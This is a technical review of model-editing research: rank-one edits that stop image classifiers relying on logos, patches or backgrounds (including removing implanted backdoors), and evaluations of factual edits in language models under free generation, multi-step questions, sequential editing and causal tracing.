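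## Rewriting one layer so that the cue is ignored

Ablation can't separate a cue from useful features when the same filters carry both. A rank-one edit might, because it changes what a layer does with one kind of input without removing the filters. Bau and colleagues edited image generators this way in 2020, two years before ROME. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to classifiers.

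### Editing a prediction rule

Suppose a classifier fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels. Santurkar and colleagues take the layer's input features for a wooden wheel as the key and its output for an ordinary wheel as the value. After the edit, the layer responds to a wooden wheel roughly as it does to an ordinary one.

The same edit can make a model ignore a cue. Santurkar and colleagues tried it on vehicles in snow and on household objects with the word "iPod" written on them, using one pair of examples for each edit. They edited the last layer in both tests. In a larger benchmark, they used validation data to choose the layer, and later layers tended to work better.

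Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, returned to both problems with a method that doesn't require choosing a layer. They compute how training shifted the average final representation of snowy images of an object, subtract the shift for ordinary images of it, and remove the difference from the model's representation. In a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/32), a version that writes this change into the weights raised accuracy on snowy images from 53.4% to 76.2%. A baseline that they credit to Santurkar and colleagues, which trains the model to match target representations image by image, reached 73.9%. The two methods are practically tied, since the test had only seven classes of 20 images and accuracy varied by over 20 points between classes. On the "iPod" images, the new method had a clearer lead, 99.0% to 91.1%.

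The last layer is still a popular place to edit. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language-model agents rewrite classifiers' weights on request, for example to move one visual concept to a different class. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that the agents nearly always make a rank-one change to the final layer, and that the edited classifiers end up three to four points less accurate.

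### Using the clean image as the target

Yang and colleagues use rank-one edits only to correct faults, and choose the layer by attribution. They need a corrupted image $\tilde x$, which contains the cue, and a clean counterpart $x$, which is the same image without it. For layer $l$, the key is the layer's input when the network processes the corrupted image, and the value is its output for the clean one:

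$$k_* = f_{l-1}(\tilde x) \qquad v_* = f_l(x)$$

The edit has the same form as ROME's, $W' = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, where $C$ summarises the layer's existing keys. Yang and colleagues find $\Lambda$ by gradient descent, which moves the layer's output for $k_*$ closer to $v_*$.

ROME has to search for a value that makes the model output "Paris". Here the network already produces the right value when the cue is absent, so the edit only has to map the corrupted input to that value. Yang and colleagues also edit at the level of the whole image, so nobody has to outline the cue.

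### Why the best layer varies

In a network where each layer feeds only the next, replacing any layer's output with its output on the clean image would restore the clean prediction exactly, because all later layers would compute what they did on that image. Every layer would then be an equally good place to edit.

A rank-one edit usually can't make this replacement. A convolutional layer processes many positions in an image, each with its own key. The edit moves the output at every position along the same vector $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on how much the position's key overlaps with $k_*$, but the positions that contain the cue may need different corrections. Other images may contain similar keys, and the edit will change their outputs too. A logo could have distinctive features in one layer and share most of its features with ordinary objects in another, so the best layer to edit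 depends on the cue, the data and the network. In a ResNet, each block adds its input to its output, so part of the cue can bypass the edited weights.

Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 separately to correct backdoors and spurious correlations on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ranking of the layers differed from case to case.

### From attributions to a layer score

To choose the layer, Yang and colleagues start with integrated gradients from the corrupted image to the clean one. Feature $i$ of layer $l$ gets the score

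$$M_i^l = \big(f_l(x)_i - f_l(\tilde x)_i\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat x)}{\partial f_l(\hat x)_i}\,d\alpha \qquad \hat x = \tilde x + \alpha(x - \tilde x)$$

It would be natural to add up the scores in each layer and edit the layer with the largest total. But by completeness,

$$\sum_i M_i^l = f(x) - f(\tilde x)$$

for every layer, so all the totals are the same. (In practice they would differ a little, because the formula treats each activation as if it changed in a straight line, and Yang and colleagues approximate the integral with two steps.) Patching whole layers would fail for the same reason, since restoring any layer restores the entire prediction.

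Yang and colleagues therefore combine the attributions with the direction of the edit, $C^{-1}k_*$, and take the size of the result:

$$\hat G_l = \big\|M^l\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top\big\|_F = \|M^l\| \cdot \|C^{-1}k_*\|$$

They describe this as a projection onto the edit direction. As the equation shows, however, the score is the product of two lengths, and the angle between the vectors plays no part. Here is an invented example in which removing the cue raises the correct class's score by 2:

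| Layer | Attributions | Sum | Length of attributions | Length of edit direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| B | (4, −2) | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The sums are equal, but layer A gets the better score. The length of the attributions is larger when a few features account for most of the change, or when large positive and negative effects cancel. The edit direction is longer when the key lies along directions that few other keys share, which is also when an edit should do the least damage. Both seem reasonable to look for.

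The score depends on scale in a less reasonable way. Multiplying a layer's inputs by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. But $k_*$ becomes 10 times larger and $C$ 100 times larger, so the layer's score falls by a factor of 10. The alternative version in the paper's appendix, $C^{-1/2}M^l$, has the same problem.

The method uses the score to choose a layer, edits that layer, measures the remaining gap between the two predictions, and scores the layers again. It repeats these steps until the gap is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, which was 3 points for backdoors, 7 for spurious correlations and 5 for skin lesions. One edited model may have changes in several layers.

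### Results on backdoors

Yang and colleagues added a half-transparent Firefox logo to 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% of the ImageNet images, labelled them all as one target class, and trained ResNet-18 networks on the resulting datasets. Attack success is the percentage of images with the logo that the network assigns to that class. Fine-tuning retrains only the last convolutional layer, and projection is the version of ClArC that removes a direction from the activations.

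| Method | Clean images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 93.7 | 99.9 | 69.1 | 87.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.8 | 73.1 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.6 | 13.2 | 68.4 | 21.9 |
| Projection | 20 | 90.0 | 6.2 | 65.4 | 8.1 |
| Rank-one, final layer | 1 | 92.9 | 2.6 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| Rank-one, chosen layers | 1 | 93.7 | 1.3 | 66.8 | 1.6 |
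| Rank-one, chosen layers | 20 | 93.6 | 0.3 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

A rank-one edit using one clean image works far better than fine-tuning with 20. Most of that improvement comes from the form of the edit, since editing the final layer already lowers attack success to about 3%. Choosing layers by attribution roughly halves the remaining attack success, but lowers ImageNet accuracy by another point. The choice of layers made more difference for a second logo, where attack success on ImageNet was 15.2% after editing the final layer and 6.2% after editing the layers chosen by attribution.

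Editing with a single corrupted image also worked for logos at other positions and strengths, with attack success between 5% and 10% in every case. Those networks had seen the logo in all these forms during training, so this doesn't show whether the edit would work for unfamiliar triggers.

### Results on spurious correlations and feature leakage

To study spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues put the logo on about half of the training images of one class and kept the correct labels. The network then recognised the class more easily when the logo was present. They ran a similar test with an EfficientNet-B4 on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which some of the benign lesions appear next to coloured patches. They made clean images by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the photograph.

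Each cell gives accuracy without the cue and then with it, in per cent. The two figures should be close. The rank-one edits used one clean image for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ten for ISIC, while fine-tuning used 20 throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.4 / 100.0 | 81.3 / 91.7 | 61.5 / 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.0 / 99.6 | 64.6 / 75.0 | 53.0 / 64.5 |
| Rank-one, final layer | 96.7 / 98.9 | 81.3 / 87.5 | 60.0 / 64.5 |
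| Rank-one, chosen layers | 94.3 / 96.2 | 81.7 / 85.8 | 61.0 / 62.5 |

The ISIC result is the most useful, because nobody added the patches for the experiment. The gap fell from 26 points to 1.5, and overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. The edited network is no better at recognising benign lesions without patches, but detecting a patch no longer raises its accuracy on those that have one.

Again, the choice of layer improves the result less than the edit itself does. On ImageNet, the chosen layers give a gap of 4.2 points instead of 6.3. The validation set has 50 images per class, so this difference corresponds to about one image.

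Feature leakage means that a network partly relies on a region that contains no information. In BlockMNIST, each handwritten digit has an empty block above or below it. Editing the chosen layers with one clean image reduced the leakage measure from 3.60 to 2.42. Editing the final layer reduced it to 2.66, and fine-tuning with 20 images reduced it to 2.93. Accuracy stayed at about 99%, but much of the leakage remained.

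The method helped much less on Waterbirds. With ten clean images, worst-group accuracy in a ResNet-34 rose from 62.9% to 69.2%, or to 66.8% when only the final layer changed. Yang and colleagues report only 63.6% for group-robust training, but other published results for such training are far higher, so their baseline was probably poorly tuned.

### How often the score picks the best layer

To test the score, Yang and colleagues edited each candidate layer separately, ranked the layers by the outcome, and checked where the highest-scoring layer fell in that ranking.

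| Network | Models | Candidate layers | Best layer chosen | Choice among the best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% |

These percentages amount to 9 correct choices out of 12, where random guessing would get about one. This is good evidence that the score is informative, even though it depends on scale. A comparison with a simple rule, such as always choosing the layer that was best in other models, would make the evidence more convincing. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) uses training instead of attributions to choose where to edit.

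### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why correcting a fault should be easier than teaching a classifier about a new environment. One is that the key $k_*$ lies in the span of the existing keys (it is a weighted sum of them). They argue that a key with a component outside this span would disrupt what the layer has learned.

The proof assumes that the model was trained on both the clean and the corrupted images. It then includes $k_*$ in the set of existing keys, so the conclusion holds by definition. The assumption is reasonable for a backdoor or a patch in the training data, but it is false for a cue that first appears after training.

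It's not clear that it would matter if the existing keys failed to span the input space, though. AlphaEdit is designed to change a layer only in directions that existing keys don't use. And a layer with a few hundred input channels receives so many keys that they will usually span the whole space.

The other argument is that very few image pairs should be enough. Its proof shows that the edit fits a pair if the training error on that pair goes to zero. The proof doesn't cover other images with the same cue, but there is good empirical evidence that the edit also works on them when the cue is a logo or patch.

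The layer score is also a first-order proxy. It is justified for a tiny step in the direction of the edit, but the real edit goes much further and may leave the range where the slope is informative. Because the score is a length, it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether editing a layer would narrow the gap or widen it. Scoring the layers again after each edit helps with the first problem, and checking the gap and overall accuracy should reveal the second. That check needs labelled data, so the method uses more than "one clean image" suggests.

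### Compared with ablation

The rank-one edit seems better for a compact cue that varies little, such as a logo, a watermark or a coloured patch. COAR-Edit used ten image pairs against a CIFAR-10 backdoor, while Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated theirs with one pair. The backdoors and measures differ, and an image that is no longer assigned to the target class may still get another wrong label, but the rank-one method needs much less computation. Its layer score takes two gradient evaluations per pair and a summary of each layer's keys, whereas COAR needs many ablated runs.

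On Waterbirds, ablation with COAR-Edit improved worst-group accuracy about three times as much as rewriting one layer did. Forests and lakes vary much more than a logo does, so a key from one background may overlap only weakly with keys from others. COAR-Edit also needs only examples from each group, not two versions of the same image.

The rank-one edit needs a clean counterpart of the image to supply the value it writes. Yang and colleagues point out that the cleaning can be rough, and covering a patch with skin is easy. But a bird always has some background, so it isn't obvious what a clean Waterbirds image would be. The method has also only been tried on images. When people can recognise a cue but can't cut it out, SHIFT's approach of judging and ablating features is more practical.

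## Checking that the edit holds

An edit can correct the example that prompted it and still fail on a reworded question, a related fact, or an image of the same bird against a different background. For factual edits, it makes sense to decide first how to score answers, because lenient scoring accounts for much of the reported success of editing.

### Free generation

Most papers on editing facts test their edits with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it would have predicted each token. An early error therefore can't lead to later ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual test also reuses the prompt from the edit, cuts the output at the length of the correct answer, and gives credit for partial matches.

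QAEdit, a more realistic test, uses 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. For each question a model got wrong, researchers edited in the right answer, let the model respond freely, and had another language model judge the response. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with about 96% in the usual test. Two methods that store edits in added modules, GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), lowered the average. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

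The next table shows where the difference comes from. Each row keeps the changes above it and adds one more. The figures are percentages for Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Let the model generate every token | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Have a judge assess the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
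| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change causes the largest drop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Repeating a correct name is a failure to stop rather than a factual error, so the last row somewhat understates what the models had learned, though it is still the closest to what a user would see.

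### Rephrasings and neighbouring facts

Free generation lowers the scores on rephrased questions too. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, they fell from 86.5% to 57.0% on QAEdit.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a rephrasing. zsRE rewords the question, whereas CounterFact puts irrelevant text in front of the prompt, according to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). This may be why the Qwen3-8B edits described earlier carried over to far fewer rephrasings on CounterFact than on zsRE. An editor should test the kinds of rewording that users are likely to produce.

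Neighbouring facts need their own test because an edit that generalises well can also spread too far. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) compares repeated MEMIT edits with a version that also includes neighbouring facts. In one set of results, adding these facts raised the success score on neighbouring facts from 78% to 95% and lowered the score on rephrasings from 74% to 70%. If an edit includes neighbouring facts, the test should use different ones.

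A general benchmark can't replace this check, because its score can barely move even when the model's outputs change substantially. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, note that earlier work on editing longer texts relied on MMLU, where no method moved accuracy by more than 1.2%. They instead compared the model's outputs on a related Wikipedia document, a random document and an unrelated fact before and after an edit. On one of their two datasets, word overlap with Llama 3 8B's original outputs fell from 100 to between 48 and 63, depending on the method. Some of this change is harmless rewording, since similarity in meaning stayed between 78 and 86.

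### Questions that take several steps

ROME's edits often fail on questions that combine the new fact with another one. Setting the multi-step scores that Zhao and colleagues report for GPT-2 XL beside their single-fact scores shows the size of the gap:

| Method | Single fact (%) | Multi-step questions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5 | 12.5 | 49.0 |
| CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 | 36.1 |
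| MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 | 24.9 |

MCircKE, which trains only the components in a traced circuit, roughly halves ROME's gap. Zhao and colleagues found that two-step questions used components in the middle and late layers that were inactive when the model recalled a single fact. The circuit also has to be large enough. In GPT-2 Large, keeping only 100 to 300 connections left single-fact accuracy at about 62% but reduced accuracy on four-step questions to about 25%.

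Some of the gap comes from facts the model lacked before the edit. Suppose the edit changes a football coach's nationality and the question asks for the coach's head of state. If GPT-2 XL can't name the new country's head of state, it will fail the question however well the edit worked. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, avoided this problem by training small models on artificial facts. Niu counted a two-step question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit, the edit had changed the single fact, and the correct new answer followed from a fact already in the data.

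In a plain transformer, 0% to 3% of the two-step answers changed as they should. In a transformer that runs the same layers several times, 4% to 30% did. Adding a shared memory that the model reads repeatedly raised this to 71% to 96%, with or without the repeated layers. Niu concludes that an edit carries over when it changes a place that later computation reads again. These percentages may not apply to large pretrained models, but an editor can use the same test design.

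### Whether the old fact is still there

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite the old fact or only stop the model from retrieving it. They trained a mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry,

$$\hat W \odot K$$

sets some of the edited weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix but all with the same mask. The training objective favoured masks that made the old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the outputs close to those of the original model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 new edits. For MEMIT, they masked one of the edited layers and tested 1,000 new edits.

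| Model | Method | Weights removed (%) | Old answer beats new one (%) | Same top prediction as original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ROME | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MEMIT | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Without the mask, the old answer won in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask also blocked many new edits. When Holmov and colleagues applied it during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

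Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits they studied suppress the old fact instead of erasing it. They explain this by the strength of the signal that an edit adds. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution to the answer 35 times larger, and attention in later layers passed it on. Later MLP layers behaved much as they did for the original facts. When a mask removed the excess attention, the old answers returned.

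Defenders of editing can reasonably reply that a correction only has to change what the model answers, and suppression does that. Models often have several routes to a fact, so it's unsurprising that changing one matrix leaves some of them intact. The shared mask may also reflect ROME's formula more than the way models store facts. Every ROME edit to a layer multiplies its key by the same $C^{-1}$, which enlarges rarely used directions, so edits to unrelated facts may rely on many of the same weights.

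The mask can also succeed without showing that the model remembered the old fact. In the original Llama model, the old answers had an average probability of only 0.0025%, so the comparison there is between two very unlikely answers. Agreement with the original model's top prediction is better evidence that the mask undoes the edit, but that prediction may not be the old fact.

Even so, the results are good evidence that an edit can pass the usual tests and still be easy to undo. This hardly matters when the edit updates the name of a head of state, but it does when the edit is meant to remove private or dangerous information. In that case, the editor should try to recover the old answer with a mask or brief retraining.

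### Stability after many edits

Some methods that work for one edit fail almost completely after many. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections to Llama 3 8B one after another, the final model answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly with ROME, none with MEMIT, and 22.9% with fine-tuning.

Basic ROME and MEMIT edits protect a sample of the model's original knowledge, but not the facts added by earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* links the resulting damage to growth in the edited matrix. It also proves upper limits on that growth for three approaches, assuming that the keys and the requested changes stay within fixed bounds.

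- If each edit ignores the earlier ones, every change can be equally large. The total can grow in proportion to the number of edits, $t$.
- If each edit also protects the keys of earlier edits, the matrix that it inverts grows with $t$. The change at step $t$ is then at most proportional to $1/t$, and the total grows no faster than $\log t$.
- If the method solves for all the edits jointly, the total change is a sum that grows with $t$ multiplied by an inverse that shrinks as $1/t$. The total stays below a constant.

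The one-edit-at-a-time version of MEMIT described earlier finds this joint solution. After rearranging, its update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \lambda_1\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1} \qquad A_t = A_{t-1} + \lambda_1 k_t k_t^\top$$

where $A_0 = \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top$ represents the original knowledge. This is recursive least squares, a standard technique in statistics. The term in brackets is what the current matrix still gets wrong, so the update takes account of what earlier edits already do to the new key.

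A model with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the weight starts at 0, every edit has key 1 and target output 1, and the original knowledge also counts as 1. The first two approaches calculate the missing amount from the original weight, so it is 1 for every edit.

| Edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier keys | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
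| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 1.00 |

This is an extreme case, because real edits have different keys and an editor can measure the missing amount from the current model. But the three approaches ranked in the same order in the paper's experiments. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary sequential versions of MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 edits, while the version equivalent to a joint edit was still usable after 10,000.

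Qwen3-8B remained usable in some respects after 10,000 CounterFact edits. It still gave 91.3% of the new answers, and its MMLU accuracy was only 2 points lower than after 1,000 edits. But it kept its original output on just 8.8% of unrelated prompts. The norms of the edited matrices also kept growing slowly, from 170 to 212 in layer 4.

The guarantee may not hold when a method edits several layers that depend on one another, as MEMIT normally does, because sequential edits may then no longer match a joint edit. It may also fail if the model starts to break down, because the keys and requested changes can grow beyond the assumed bounds.

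### Fine-tuning as a competitor

Fine-tuning has a poor reputation in model editing, and it looked much worse than ROME in ROME's original tests. Later work suggests that the comparisons used it badly. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) got competitive results with fine-tuning by also training on edit prompts preceded by random text and on random facts that should not change.

Yang, Tang and colleagues found that researchers editing models typically trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through all the facts repeatedly. For 1,000 zsRE edits, switching to that order and changing nothing else raised success from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B. Training on several facts at once also did less damage to general ability.

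They then tried fine-tuning different parts of every layer. The model learned the new facts in nearly every case, so the researchers chose mainly by how well it kept its general ability. The table shows results after 3,000 zsRE edits, scored with free generation. Each cell gives the percentages for new answers, rephrasings and general ability, in that order.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
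|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – / – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

Fine-tuning was also used to make 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The edited model gave 99.8% of the new answers, and 57.6% when the questions were rephrased. Its general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

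These results are impressive, but the comparison was meant to represent edits that arrive over time, and fine-tuning had all the facts at once. Joint editing also helps MEMIT a great deal, so some of fine-tuning's lead may come from this. Needing all the facts together is a small problem in practice, though, because retraining Llama 3 8B on all 3,000 takes about 14 minutes, at 0.27 seconds per edit. A more serious gap is that the main comparison doesn't test neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning also did poorly on CounterFact's rephrasings, with only 11.8% on Qwen2.5 7B, although adding varied prompts to the training data helped.

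Xiong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for longer texts, reporting that fine-tuning beat AnyEdit, the best specialised method, by 6.8 points on average and by 10.8 when editing in batches. The 6.8-point lead comes from Llama 3 8B on one dataset. On the other, the same calculation gives a lead of 2.0 points, and fine-tuning preserved unrelated outputs less well than AnyEdit. Fine-tuning is at least a strong baseline, and an editor who doesn't compare against it can't tell whether a more elaborate method was worthwhile.

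### Swapping the cue in an image

For a classifier, the basic check is worst-group accuracy on images not used to choose the edit. This accuracy can improve even if the classifier still uses the cue, because the cue's effect may now be too small to change the predicted class. A paired-input test reveals the remaining effect.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure it with matched images that keep the bird but remove or replace the background. If $d$ is a distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, the remaining effect is

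$$\frac{d(p_{\text{corrected}},\,p_{\text{cue-free}})}{d(p_{\text{original}},\,p_{\text{cue-free}})}$$

A remaining effect of 0 means that the corrected prediction matches the one for the cue-free image. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%, but the remaining effect fell only from 0.89 to 0.61. Wang and Lu's method, which replaces activations at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue, reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.8% and a remaining effect of 0.14.

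The measure favours their method because they trained it to reproduce the cue-free predictions. A retrained classifier could also get a high value because its predictions changed for reasons unrelated to the cue. Comparing the edited model's own outputs on the two images avoids this problem.

Wang and Lu also replaced the activations at the cue's location one layer at a time. Beyond a median depth of 57% to 66% of the network, this no longer undid most of the cue's effect, because other locations carried it too. Correcting only the original location in a late layer can therefore miss much of the cue. Late-layer edits that apply across the whole image could still work, but this result is a good reason to test them with pairs.

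### A second cue

Removing one cue can expose a classifier's reliance on another. Suppose a classifier identifies types of car, and the car itself adds 1 to the score of the correct class. The background adds 2 if it fits the class and subtracts 2 if it doesn't. An object beside the car adds 1.5 if it fits and subtracts 1.5 if it doesn't. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

| Background | Object | Score before the edit | Score without the background's effect |
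|---|---|---|---|
| Fits | Fits | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't fit | Fits | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Fits | Doesn't fit | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The edit completely removes the background's effect, but the model now misclassifies the third group, which it used to get right. The weight on the object hasn't changed, but the background no longer compensates when the object is misleading. Worst-group accuracy is 0% before and after the edit, so it doesn't reflect the new failure. Further training can make this worse by also increasing the weight on the object.

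Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to study this problem. City cars such as sedans usually appear with city backgrounds and objects such as fire hydrants, while trucks and vans usually appear with country roads and animals. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, and neither matches in only 0.25%. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training gets 97.6% accuracy on average and 28.4% on its worst group.

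Li, Evtimov and colleagues recommend measuring how far accuracy falls below average when only the background is unusual, when only the object is unusual, and when both are. Many of the correction methods they tested reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on another. They tested training methods rather than edits to a finished model, so their results don't show how often editing has this effect.

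They also found a cue in ImageNet that researchers had overlooked. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark lowered overall accuracy less for a network trained on restyled images, which discourage the use of texture, but it raised that network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. The validation set has 50 carton images, so the 12-point difference is six images.

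If the editor knows both cues, each needs its own image pairs. *GRIT* (2025) makes them for UrbanCars by replacing the background while keeping the car and the object, and then replacing only the object. If the second cue is unknown, the editor can repeat the search for cues on the edited model. *SpurLens* (2025) automates such a search for models that take images and text. For several of these models, it identified gloves as a cue for motorcycles and trailer hitches as a cue for trucks.

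### Acceptance checklist

For an edited fact:

1. Score complete, freely generated answers to prompts like the ones users will write, including rephrasings.
2. Compare answers about neighbouring facts and unrelated topics with those of the unedited model, and run a general benchmark as well.
3. Ask multi-step questions that depend on the new fact, after confirming that the model knows the other steps.
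4. If the old answer must be unrecoverable, try to recover it.
5. After each batch of edits, test the earlier edits again and check whether the size of the edited matrix is still growing.
6. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the same facts and run the same tests on it.

For an edited classifier:

1. Measure accuracy in every group on new test images.
2. Swap each known cue separately and measure how much the edited model's output changes.
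3. Check the groups in which only one cue is unusual, and search the edited model for cues that nobody has labelled.

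## Does editing the located layer work better? Tests on stored facts

ROME's success shows that editing a middle MLP layer can change a fact, but not that causal tracing was needed to find the layer, because the same edit might work just as well in another layer. Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no relation between how strongly tracing points to a layer and how well an edit there works.

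### 652 facts and nine layers

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effect outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If editing works better at the located layer, a fact traced to layer 17 should be harder to change at layer 6.

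They edited every fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, the last layer of the model. The rewrite score measures how much an edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores $0.93/0.98 \approx 0.95$.

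The tracing effect is also a fraction. In the notation used earlier for causal tracing, it is

$$\frac{P_{*,h} - P_*}{P - P_*}$$

so 0 means that restoring the activations did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the right answer. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect over all tokens.

At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13. Facts with a strong trace at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

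They then fitted regressions to the scores from all the layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the layer regression, with a separate slope for each layer, raised the explained variance to 94.8%.

### How much there was to explain

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because there was very little variation to explain among the first eight layers tested. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

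The published regression errors show how much the last layer contributes. Predictions based on the layer had a root-mean-square error of 0.073, which implies a total variance of about $0.073^2/(1-0.947) \approx 0.10$. If eight layers average 0.98 and the ninth scores zero, the variance between layers is

$$\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\cdot 0.98^2 \approx 0.095$$

or about 95% of the total. So edits at layer 28 evidently failed almost completely, and this one contrast accounts for nearly all of the layer's explanatory power. The failure has a simple cause. ROME changes the output at the subject's last token, and after the last MLP layer there is no attention left to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

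Tracing has more room to help under other editing methods and scores. The last column of the table divides tracing's contribution by the variance that the choice of layer doesn't explain.

| Score | Editing method | Layer alone (%) | Layer and tracing (%) | Share of the rest explained by tracing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | ROME | 94.7 | 94.8 | 2 |
| Rewrite | MEMIT | 67.7 | 67.8 | 0.3 |
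| Rewrite | Fine-tuning one layer | 75.6 | 75.8 | 0.8 |
| Rephrasings | ROME | 27.9 | 30.3 | 3 |
| Rephrasings | MEMIT | 24.6 | 26.9 | 3 |
| Neighbouring facts | ROME | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Average of the three | ROME | 62.0 | 62.9 | 2 |

The rephrasing rows best address the ceiling problem, because edits differ a lot in how well they carry over to rephrasings, and the layer explains only about a quarter of the differences. Tracing still explains only about 3% of what remains. Even that 3% may not be useful, since the regression would count a link between stronger traces and worse edits in the same way. For the average of the three scores, the relation was somewhat negative at most layers. The ceiling exaggerates the contrast between layer and tracing, but it doesn't explain why tracing predicts so little.

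Hase and colleagues also considered that most facts might be spread across so many layers that any layer holds part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. The result also held on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL, when they took traces only at the subject's last token, when they used a window of ten layers, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

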